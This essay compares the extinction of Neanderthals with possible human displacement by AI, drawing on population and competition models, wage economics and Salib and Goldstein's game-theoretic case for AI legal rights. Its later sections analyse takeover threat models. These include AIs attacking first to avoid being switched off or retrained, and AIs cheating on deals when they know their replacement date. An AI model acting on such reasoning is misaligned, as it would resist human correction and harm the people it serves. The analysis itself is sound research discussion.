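There is very little direct evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals. Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man from Iraq, had a cut in one rib. In 2009, Churchill and colleagues compared it with wounds they had made by stabbing and shooting animal carcasses with stone points, and thought a light thrown spear was a likely cause. The attacker could therefore have been a modern human, because researchers associate such spears more often with modern humans than with Neanderthals. A Neanderthal skull from Saint-Césaire in France has a healed wound that may have come from a blade. Researchers can't tell from either wound who caused it, and both Neanderthals lived long enough to start healing.

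Somebody cut and broke the Neanderthal bones from Goyet in Belgium in ways that suggest cannibalism. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the individuals whose sex they could determine were women or older girls and two young males. They found no close relatives among them, and chemical traces in the bones suggest that they came from outside the area. They may have been captives from another group, but other Neanderthals could have captured them, and the genetic results don't show who ate them.

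The lack of evidence doesn't rule out a good deal of violence. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues screened the remains of 34 late Neanderthals, many of them only fragments of bone or single teeth. If modern humans had killed one Neanderthal in 50, we would expect fewer than one victim in the sample. A spear through the stomach might also leave no mark on the skeleton. Even this rate of killing could have contributed to their extinction. In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated that if Neanderthal mortality was about 2% higher than that of modern humans, the Neanderthals could have died out in about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

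Hoel therefore has reason to suspect violence, but "we likely murdered the lot" goes well beyond the evidence. The comparison best supports the advantage argument if there was little killing. If our ancestors murdered most of the Neanderthals, it fits the inheritance argument better, because our ancestors' aggression would then have helped cause the replacement.

### How a small difference adds up

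Zubrow's result doesn't depend on violence, since the extra deaths could have come from hunger or cold. *Living on the edge* (Degioanni and colleagues, 2019) calculated that a 2.7% fall in fertility among young Neanderthal women could also have ended the population within 10,000 years, and an 8% fall within 4,000. Both calculations show that a difference too small to find in the fossils would have been enough to cause extinction, but they don't show that Neanderthals had higher mortality or lower fertility.

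The arithmetic is simple. If one population grows faster than another by a steady difference *d* each year, the ratio between them is multiplied by e^(*d* × *t*) after *t* years. The ratio has changed a thousandfold when e^(*d* × *t*) = 1,000, which gives

*t* = ln(1,000) / *d* ≈ 6.9 / *d*.

| Yearly difference in growth | Time for the ratio to change a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 6,900 years |
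| 1% | About 690 years |
| 10% | About 69 years |
| One side doubles every year and the other stays the same (*d* = ln 2, or about 0.69) | About 10 years |

A difference of 0.1% a year is about 2.5% over a 25-year generation. For every 1,000 Neanderthal children who grew up to have families, 1,025 modern human children would have done so. No parent could have noticed the difference, but it would turn equal numbers into a ratio of a thousand to one in about the time the two groups overlapped in north-western Europe. If Neanderthals had started with a tenfold advantage in numbers, reaching that ratio would have taken another 2,300 years.

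The last row describes the case that worries people about machines. The supply of hardware limits how long a population of machines could keep doubling every year, but ten years of doubling would leave people very little time to respond.

However, the ratio of AI systems to people could rise a thousandfold without reducing the human population. This would happen if the number of people stayed at eight billion while the number of running AI systems rose from eight billion to eight trillion. Whether the larger population harms the smaller one depends on whether they need the same things.

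### Competition for the same resources

In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), William Banks and colleagues concluded that the Neanderthals died out because modern humans outcompeted them for the same resources, and not because of the climate. They combined the locations of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate to estimate where each group could have lived before, during and after a severe cold period about 40,000 years ago. When the climate improved, Neanderthals could have lived across much of Europe, but their range shrank towards southern Spain and Portugal while that of modern humans grew.

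Most sites have no human bones, so this method depends on knowing which group made the tools at each one. Sümer and colleagues note that who made which tools is still heavily debated. Researchers found only recently that modern humans made one style of tools from central and north-western Europe. Banks and colleagues may therefore have assigned some of their sites to the wrong group.

Axel Timmermann reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading, interbreeding and competing for food across Europe and Asia as the climate changed. Sudden cold periods hurt Neanderthals in some regions but had only a limited effect on their total population. Interbreeding could account for their disappearance only if competition for food was weak. The simulation matched the actual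 disappearance well when modern humans were better at getting food.

### When competition leads to exclusion

The standard model of this kind of competition consists of two equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Let *N* be the number of Neanderthals and *M* the number of modern humans:

d*N*/d*t* = *r*ₙ × *N* × (1 − (*N* + *a* × *M*) / *K*ₙ)

d*M*/d*t* = *r*ₘ × *M* × (1 − (*M* + *a* × *N*) / *K*ₘ)

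*K* is a group's carrying capacity, the largest population the land could support if the other group were absent. *r* is how fast a group grows when food is plentiful. *a* is the overlap in the resources the two groups use. If *a* is 1, a member of the other group takes as much of a group's food as one of its own members does, and if *a* is 0, they take none. For simplicity, the overlap here is the same in both directions.

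If modern humans have filled the land (*M* = *K*ₘ) and only a few Neanderthals remain, the Neanderthals can recover only if *K*ₙ is greater than *a* × *K*ₘ. For example, suppose a region could support 10,000 Neanderthals or 12,000 modern humans, and the overlap *a* is 0.9. The modern humans then use as much of the Neanderthals' food as 10,800 Neanderthals would. Since the land can feed only 10,000 Neanderthals, the last of them die out.

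The table gives the final numbers for this and some other cases. All the figures are invented, and the Neanderthals' carrying capacity is 10,000 in every case.

| Carrying capacity of the rival | Overlap | Neanderthals in the end | Rivals in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.5 | About 5,300 | About 9,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | About 5,300 | About 5,300 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 100,000 |
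| 100,000 | 0.05 | About 5,000 | About 99,700 |

If a rival's carrying capacity is 20% higher than the Neanderthals', the Neanderthals die out when the overlap is 0.9, but more than half of them survive when it is 0.5. If the capacities are equal, both groups survive at reduced numbers even when the overlap is large. A rival with ten times the Neanderthals' capacity can drive them to extinction with an overlap only slightly above 0.1.

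The two growth rates affect how long the process takes, but not any of these results. In the first row, the last Neanderthals decline at 8% of their normal growth rate. If that normal rate is 2% a year, they decline by 0.16% a year and take about 4,300 years to fall a thousandfold. If both groups bred and died ten times as fast, this would take about 430 years.

The exception occurs when the groups interfere with each other so much that *a* is greater than 1, perhaps because they fight. Each group can then keep the other out once it is established, so the one that gets ahead first wins. Faster growth can decide which group that is.

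The same reasoning suggests that the danger from fast machines comes less from their speed than from the resources they can use. If the Earth could support ten billion people or, with no people, a trillion machines, the machines' capacity would be a hundred times ours. An overlap of just over 0.01 would then be enough to exclude us, which means each machine would take about a hundredth of what a person needs. Speed could still matter indirectly, because machines that think faster could work out sooner how to run more machines on the same electricity.

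Michael Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modelled an effect of this kind in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016). In their model, a group with more advanced tools and skills can support more people on the same land, and a larger group can in turn maintain more skills. As a result, a small population of modern humans can displace a larger population of Neanderthals if it starts with a large enough cultural advantage, even if the two groups are equally intelligent. This feedback is more worrying than a fixed difference in carrying capacity because the advantage grows as the winners spread.

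### Replacement with no advantage at all

Modern humans may not even have needed better tools to replace the Neanderthals. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman, in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* (2017), modelled Europe as a fixed number of territories, each with one small band. Now and then a band dies out by chance, and another takes its place. Neither group is better at anything, but new bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa, while no Neanderthals arrive from outside.

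Because of that difference, modern humans eventually replace the Neanderthals. Another band of modern humans can arrive even after Neanderthals have filled every territory, but once modern humans have filled them all, no Neanderthals remain to come back. Suppose there are 100 territories. The descendants of a newly arrived band then have a one in a hundred chance of eventually filling all of them. If a new band arrives every 50 years, the one that succeeds will arrive after about 5,000 years on average. Kolodny and Feldman found that chance and migration could explain the replacement under a wide range of assumptions. They present this as the baseline that any explanation based on modern humans' superiority has to improve on.

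The discovery that early groups like the one at Ranis died out fits this picture fairly well. Modern humans may have failed to settle Europe several times before they succeeded, and they could keep trying because more of them were on the way. A company that can restart its AI agents after every failure has a similar advantage over people, who have no second population to replace them.

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years, with no modern humans in the model. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. They then added Allee effects, the difficulties small populations have in finding mates or getting help with hunting and childcare, and random variation in births, deaths and sex ratio. With all three factors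 combined, populations of every size they tested could go extinct.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have since tested part of this explanation. If inbreeding had gradually weakened the Neanderthals, late ones should carry more harmful mutations than early ones, as happened in some other extinct or endangered species. Three different measures showed no significant increase. The team also sequenced in detail the genome of a woman who lived at Goyet about 45,000 years ago, and found no sign of recent inbreeding among her ancestors, unlike in some much older Neanderthals from Siberia. This is good evidence against slow genetic decline as the main cause, although it comes from only a few genomes. Small populations of healthy people could still have died out through bad luck.

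### Absorption

Akey thinks modern humans slowly overwhelmed the Neanderthals by numbers and absorbed them into their own population. A mathematical model by Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini (2025) shows how this could work. If small groups of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal populations, they could dilute the Neanderthals' DNA until almost all of it was gone in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

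That is longer than the known overlap in Europe, although contact elsewhere may have started earlier. A bigger problem is that if Neanderthal groups had been taking in modern humans for thousands of years, some of the last Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors, but none of the 16 with usable DNA did. Tsoupas and colleagues' simulations also best reproduced the pattern of Neanderthal ancestry across Europe when the two groups rarely had children together. Modern humans probably absorbed some Neanderthals, but it is doubtful that they absorbed most of them.

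The models are compatible. A small, scattered population could have lost territory to competitors, lost some of its young people to other groups and then died out during a few bad winters. Competition seems to me the most likely main cause, because it fits the timing of the disappearance without requiring much interbreeding or a genetic decline that the DNA doesn't show. But Kolodny and Feldman's model fits the timing too, so we can't infer from the replacement alone that modern humans were better at anything.

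### Does one extinction support a general rule?

Two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the Neanderthals in July 2024, in the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Matthew Barnett began by giving reasons to expect AIs to trade rather than fight, even if they didn't share our values: war is expensive and might fail, and AIs would have no strong reason to unite against people. He also objected that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize power from one another, as the usual argument for AI takeover implies, history should contain far more attempts. He noted that his own values differ from those of almost everyone else on Earth, but the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

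Erich Grunewald replied that all of this was also true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for our ancestors, the Neanderthals had good reason to fight back, and modern humans had no single leader and probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals went extinct anyway, and he thought this was largely because of what modern humans did. He added that AIs might compete with us for land and energy, and that their population might be much larger than ours and grow faster. He called the analogy imperfect and said it was only one of several reasons to worry.

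Barnett replied that he accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out when it lives alongside a more intelligent one, though he thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak. He had meant to argue against the claim that this happens by default because the more intelligent population will develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share values. He thought many people on the forum believed this stronger claim, which one extinction doesn't establish.

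Barnett is right about the logic, and the genetic record adds an argument he didn't use. Li, Comi and colleagues identified two earlier waves in which modern humans passed DNA to Neanderthals, who ended up with 2.5 to 3.7% modern human ancestry. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) dates such contact to about 200,000 years ago. The Neanderthals survived for another 160,000 years. If contact between the two groups led to extinction by default, the Neanderthals should have died out after the first contact. The other extinct human species on Hoel's list don't help much to establish a rule either, because researchers know even less about how most of them died out, and several may never have met modern humans.

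However, Grunewald needs only one case, not a rule, to show that the losses war brings don't guarantee the weaker side's survival. His point is stronger if there was no war, because Barnett's argument is about whether a rational AI would choose to attack, and competitive exclusion doesn't require anyone to make that choice. A band of modern humans who had never seen a Neanderthal could have helped to starve some by killing deer that the Neanderthals would have hunted the following winter.

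Barnett said humanity was not certain to survive. He suggested that our best hope in the long run might be to merge with AIs, as the Neanderthals partly did with us. Neanderthal DNA makes up about 2% of the genomes of most people today, so a similar merger might preserve only about that much of us.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Neanderthals had no influence over what modern humans were like, whereas people build the machines. We can affect the machines' carrying capacity in the competition equations by deciding how many chips and power stations to build, and their overlap with us by deciding whether data centres may use farmland or drinking water. But no single person or government makes these decisions for the whole world. A company that adds another data centre gets all the profit but bears only a small part of any harm it causes.

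Machines also need different things from us. Neanderthals and modern humans ate the same animals and probably wanted the same caves, whereas a machine needs electricity, chips and cooling. Solar panels in a desert take almost no food from people. The Neanderthals' trouble was partly that they were so much like us, so we should compete less with AI than we did with them. Hoel thinks we should be more afraid of AI because it shares none of our DNA, while the Neanderthals shared over 99% of it. The difference in needs is the most reassuring one, but it becomes less reassuring as the number of machines grows, because a large enough population of rivals can crowd us out even if its needs barely overlap with ours.

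If Neanderthals were as intelligent as modern humans, their fate is poor evidence that greater intelligence leads to replacement. I don't think this should comfort anyone, because it would mean that a slightly higher birth rate, or just a steady supply of newcomers, was enough to replace an intelligent people who had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. Machines might have those advantages and also be more intelligent.

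The equations also leave out what either side could offer the other. Neanderthals had little that modern humans couldn't get for themselves, but today's machines depend on people to build and power them, and people own nearly everything the machines use.

Finally, the machines might change much faster than our ancestors did. kpurens notes that Africa lost far fewer of its large animals than other continents, and attributes this to their evolving alongside humans. Those animals had a very long time to adapt to hunters who improved slowly. People facing machines that improve every few months would have to adapt through laws and institutions, because evolution would be too slow. The Neanderthals could hardly have known that they were losing ground by 2.5% in a generation. Modern governments, however, count people and measure land and electricity use, so if machines began to crowd people out,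 governments should see it in the figures long before anyone starved.

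## Whether trade, law and dependence would protect people from faster machines

Unlike the Neanderthals, people today own things that their possible rivals need, so a machine that wanted more computing time could buy it from them. If the stronger side can get what it wants by trading, it may not displace the weaker side.

### Reasons to trade instead of fight

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 pages of useful research or repair ten servers in an hour, while a person can write one page or repair one server. The machine could write ten pages in the time it takes to repair one server. If it writes those pages and gives the person five of them to do the repair, it keeps the other five, and the person gets five pages for an hour's work instead of one.

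Fighting also destroys resources. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would end up with 40% on average, so both would do better to split everything evenly without a war. The losing side might also destroy its own property, as retreating armies burn their crops, and leave even less for the winner.

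Machines also depend on people to make chips and repair power lines. Salib and Goldstein think people are still far better at physical tasks such as folding laundry, but they don't expect this to last long. Even while it lasts, this advantage may not protect everyone. Machines that needed a few million technicians would have a reason to keep those technicians alive, but not necessarily anyone else.

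Shared law might protect people from faster machines. Machines that traded with one another would want courts and secure property, and if they seized the savings of everyone slower than themselves, each would risk losing its own to faster machines. But people have often denied one group the law's protection while keeping it for themselves. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian on Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of merchants of Jewish descent, even though this stifled trade and made foreigners reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

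### What an hour of human work would be worth

Comparative advantage means that people are better off trading than not trading, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn. In the example above, the machine would never trade more than ten pages for a repair, because doing the repair itself would mean giving up only ten pages. Similarly, if a machine can do an hour of human work for 10 cents, employers won't pay a person much more than that. Somebody who worked 60 hours a week would earn about $6. Both sides would still gain from the trade, but the worker would starve unless food became extraordinarily cheap.

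The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argues that machine time might not be so cheap, because machines will be used for more valuable work. If an hour of computing could earn $500 in drug research, nobody would rent it out for 10 cents to sort letters, so a person could charge much more than that to do it. Human wages therefore depend partly on whether computing remains scarce.

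They also depend on whether people need whatever is scarce. People don't need computer chips to live, so a machine that was short of chips could hire people and pay them in food or electricity. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine short of energy would do the work itself and "let humans starve in the dark".

Matthew Barnett, who expected AIs to prefer trade to war in his exchange with Grunewald, is pessimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he uses a standard economic formula in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, the number of workers *L*, capital *K* (such as factories and railways) and land *W*:

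*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is

*a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*.

Since *a* is less than 1, adding workers lowers wages unless something else grows too. An AI that can do any job counts as a worker. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.2 for *c*, and holds land fixed.

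| What changes | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| 100 times as many workers | 10% |
| 100 times as many workers and 100 times as much capital | About 40% |
| The same, with technology three times as productive | About 120% |

Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years after AI can do every job. But he expects invention to slow eventually, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. After that, each additional machine would push wages down.

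Before the Industrial Revolution, wages tended to stop falling at about the level people needed to survive, because below it workers died and labour became scarcer. Machines would remove this floor if running them cost less than feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds don't follow from the formula alone, because they also take into account that laws might protect human jobs and that some customers might prefer to hire people.

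### Living on what people own

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation will probably make most people far better off even if wages collapse, because people also have income from investments. The three founded a company that works on automation, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

The economist Robin Hanson described a similar economy in detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) and summarises it in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. The book assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", are the first cheap AI with human abilities. Most ems are copies of the best few hundred people, and they typically run at a thousand times human speed. Their numbers grow so fast that wages barely cover the cost of running an em. Most are copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. All humans have to retire too,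 but as a group they are rich and quickly get richer.

In *What the Future Holds*, which describes a conversation with Hanson, wages fall to subsistence for both people and machines, but the relatively few humans can still consume well above that level because they don't live on wages.

People would have to own something first, though. Somebody with $10,000 in shares that doubled in value every year would have about $10 million after ten years, while somebody with no shares would gain nothing. But if land also doubled in price every year, the $10 million would buy no more land than the $10,000 would have bought at the start.

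Bostrom imagined a bleaker version in which most people live idly on tiny savings and can't afford the advanced medicine around them. *Superintelligence 18*, from the reading group on his book, replies that people should do quite well if they have some investments, don't multiply too quickly and don't lose much of their property to theft or trickery. It describes these risks as not very large.

Theft and trickery seem the most serious of these risks. One commenter in the group pointed out that people who spent little on competing would have to defend their share against those who spent more, and doubted that anyone knew how to keep up that defence indefinitely. Scientific American objects in its review of Hanson's book that very clever uploads should be able to take the investment income too, and people would then survive only on welfare from the uploads. If ownership is recorded mainly on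 computers, it will also depend on the computer security that Eckersley and Sandberg worried about.

Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property even though they can't vote. Governments seldom tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. Retired humans would be less secure, since their shares and land would be just as productive if someone took them.

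### Fighting without wanting to

Two sides may fight even though both would do better to share, because neither can trust the other's promises. Salib and Goldstein think current law puts people and AIs in this position. If a company's AI has the wrong goals, the company has good reason to switch off or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to act first against the company and anyone who might help it.

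In the model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack is anything meant to disempower the other side permanently, including switching off the AIs. The numbers measure how much each side values the result.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

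If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people stay peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help much either, since they already expect people to switch them off.

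In the model, either side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. But distrust can lead to war even when both sides prefer peace. Suppose a surprise attack is worth only 2,500 and the other side attacks with probability *q*. Attacking is then worth 1,000*q* + 2,500(1 − *q*) on average, and staying peaceful is worth 3,000(1 − *q*). Attacking is better if *q* is more than one third. Each side also knows the other is making the same calculation, which gives it another reason to worry.

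It is even harder to trust a side whose power is growing. If people expected AIs to be much stronger next year, they would have a reason to act against them this year, and the AIs could work that out. Thucydides similarly attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. They think a right not to be deleted wouldn't be enough by itself, because it would benefit AIs but leave people worse off, so the AIs would doubt that people would keep respecting it.

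Contracts can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In the model, every such deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war.

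For trade to prevent attack in this model, the partners must also be very patient. Suppose each deal has a chance *d* of being the last. An unlimited series of deals is then worth 3/*d* on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is less than 0.06%. If the chance were one in a thousand, the deals would be worth only 3,000, and attacking a peaceful partner would be worth more. The numbers are arbitrary, but an AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would have little reason to wait for the benefits of trade.

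The model also keeps the payoff for an attack at 5,000 however rich trade makes the two sides, although in reality there would be more to steal. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides will still attack if each expects the other to. Legal rights could help by giving each side a reason to expect peace.

Others worry that such rights would make AIs harder to control. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who warned that giving AIs rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". It replies that human rights law has always balanced one person's rights against another's. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, or to copy or improve themselves freely. They would also require AIs to tell regulators things such as how they used their computing time.

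An AI with property could still buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would increase the danger if they helped an AI that people could resist become too powerful to resist. They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, war with that AI is practically certain if it has no rights. This assumption is doubtful because Carlsmith's calculation allows for an AI contented enough to leave us alone even without rights. Making that AI rich would do little to prevent a war but could make a later takeover easier.

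### When companies and governments no longer need people

People could also lose control without any war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and firms make what workers want to buy with that money. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials, so they have had a reason to educate people and extend political rights.

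AI could remove these reasons one at a time, without any AI planning a takeover or even disobeying anyone. Companies that let AI make their decisions take customers from slower ones. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, who can spend some of it on lobbying for lighter rules. A government funded by taxes on AI profits then has less need to please its citizens.

People might remain comfortable while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, competitive exclusion would happen through prices, with AIs outbidding people for land and energy until people could no longer afford basic needs.

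Governments compete as well. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One tries to satisfy its people's every wish, while the other becomes stronger by spending less on its people and more on resources and technology. The stronger country might eventually take over the generous one and then get rid of its own people too.

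How far the generous country falls behind depends on whether the cost of caring for its people grows with its economy. Suppose the two economies start at the same size and each would double every year if it reinvested all its output, but one country spends 20% of its output on its people and the other spends 2%. After ten years the harsher country's economy would be about 2.6 times as large, and the gap would keep growing. But if the number of people and their needs stayed the same, each country could spend the same amount every year as in the first, and the harsher country would never get more than 22.5% ahead.

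Generosity could therefore survive competition if people's needs stayed modest and didn't become more expensive to meet. Land is the obvious problem, because if machines wanted the same land and its price rose as fast as the economy grew, setting some aside for people would keep costing a large share of output.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. People who had lost their jobs might, for example, vote to stop new data centres or refuse to build them. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but people would have to act early, because a strike loses most of its force once machines can do all the work.

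Governments also look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners. Most voters have elderly relatives and expect to be old themselves, so this support might continue if everyone stopped working. Norway treats its citizens well even though its government gets a lot of money from oil. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, so its example supports securing people's political rights before governments stop needing their taxes.

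### Whether humanlike machines would keep their bargains

A machine that cared only about its own goals would keep a bargain only while the bargain was useful to it. That might protect people while they had something to sell, but not once they had retired. A machine with something like a human conscience might still keep its promises then. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might also prefer to have people do certain jobs, which would help keep human wages up.

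But people sometimes reject bargains they consider unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off. In an experiment called the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players often refuse a small share. An em that earned just enough to keep running while retired humans lived on the profits might also reject the arrangement. A more calculating machine would accept unless it had a good chance of getting more.

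In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, one reader asked how wealthy people could feel safe in such an economy, given how strong the human sense of injustice is. Another replied that the rich had felt safe among the poor through most of history. But the rich usually controlled the soldiers, while retired humans might have to rely on ems to protect them from other ems.

Employers could reduce the risk of a revolt by choosing whom to copy. Econlib (2016), in a critique of *The Age of Em*, argues that they would mostly copy humble workaholics who are content to serve. These copies would probably accept low pay, but they might also obey an employer who told them to take other people's property. Scientific American's essay on evolution similarly argues that in companies with human owners and machine workers, the owners may want to dominate others even if the machines do not.

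Learning from human writing doesn't determine how well a machine will keep its bargains, since the language models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments treated their partners very differently. Deadlines also affected GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's war games, which suggests that circumstances matter too.

A known deadline would also undermine Salib and Goldstein's argument for peaceful trade, which works only if neither side knows which deal will be the last. Either side would gain by cheating on the last deal, because it would have no later deals to lose. AI companies regularly replace old models, sometimes on dates they announce in advance, so an AI may know when its last deal will be.
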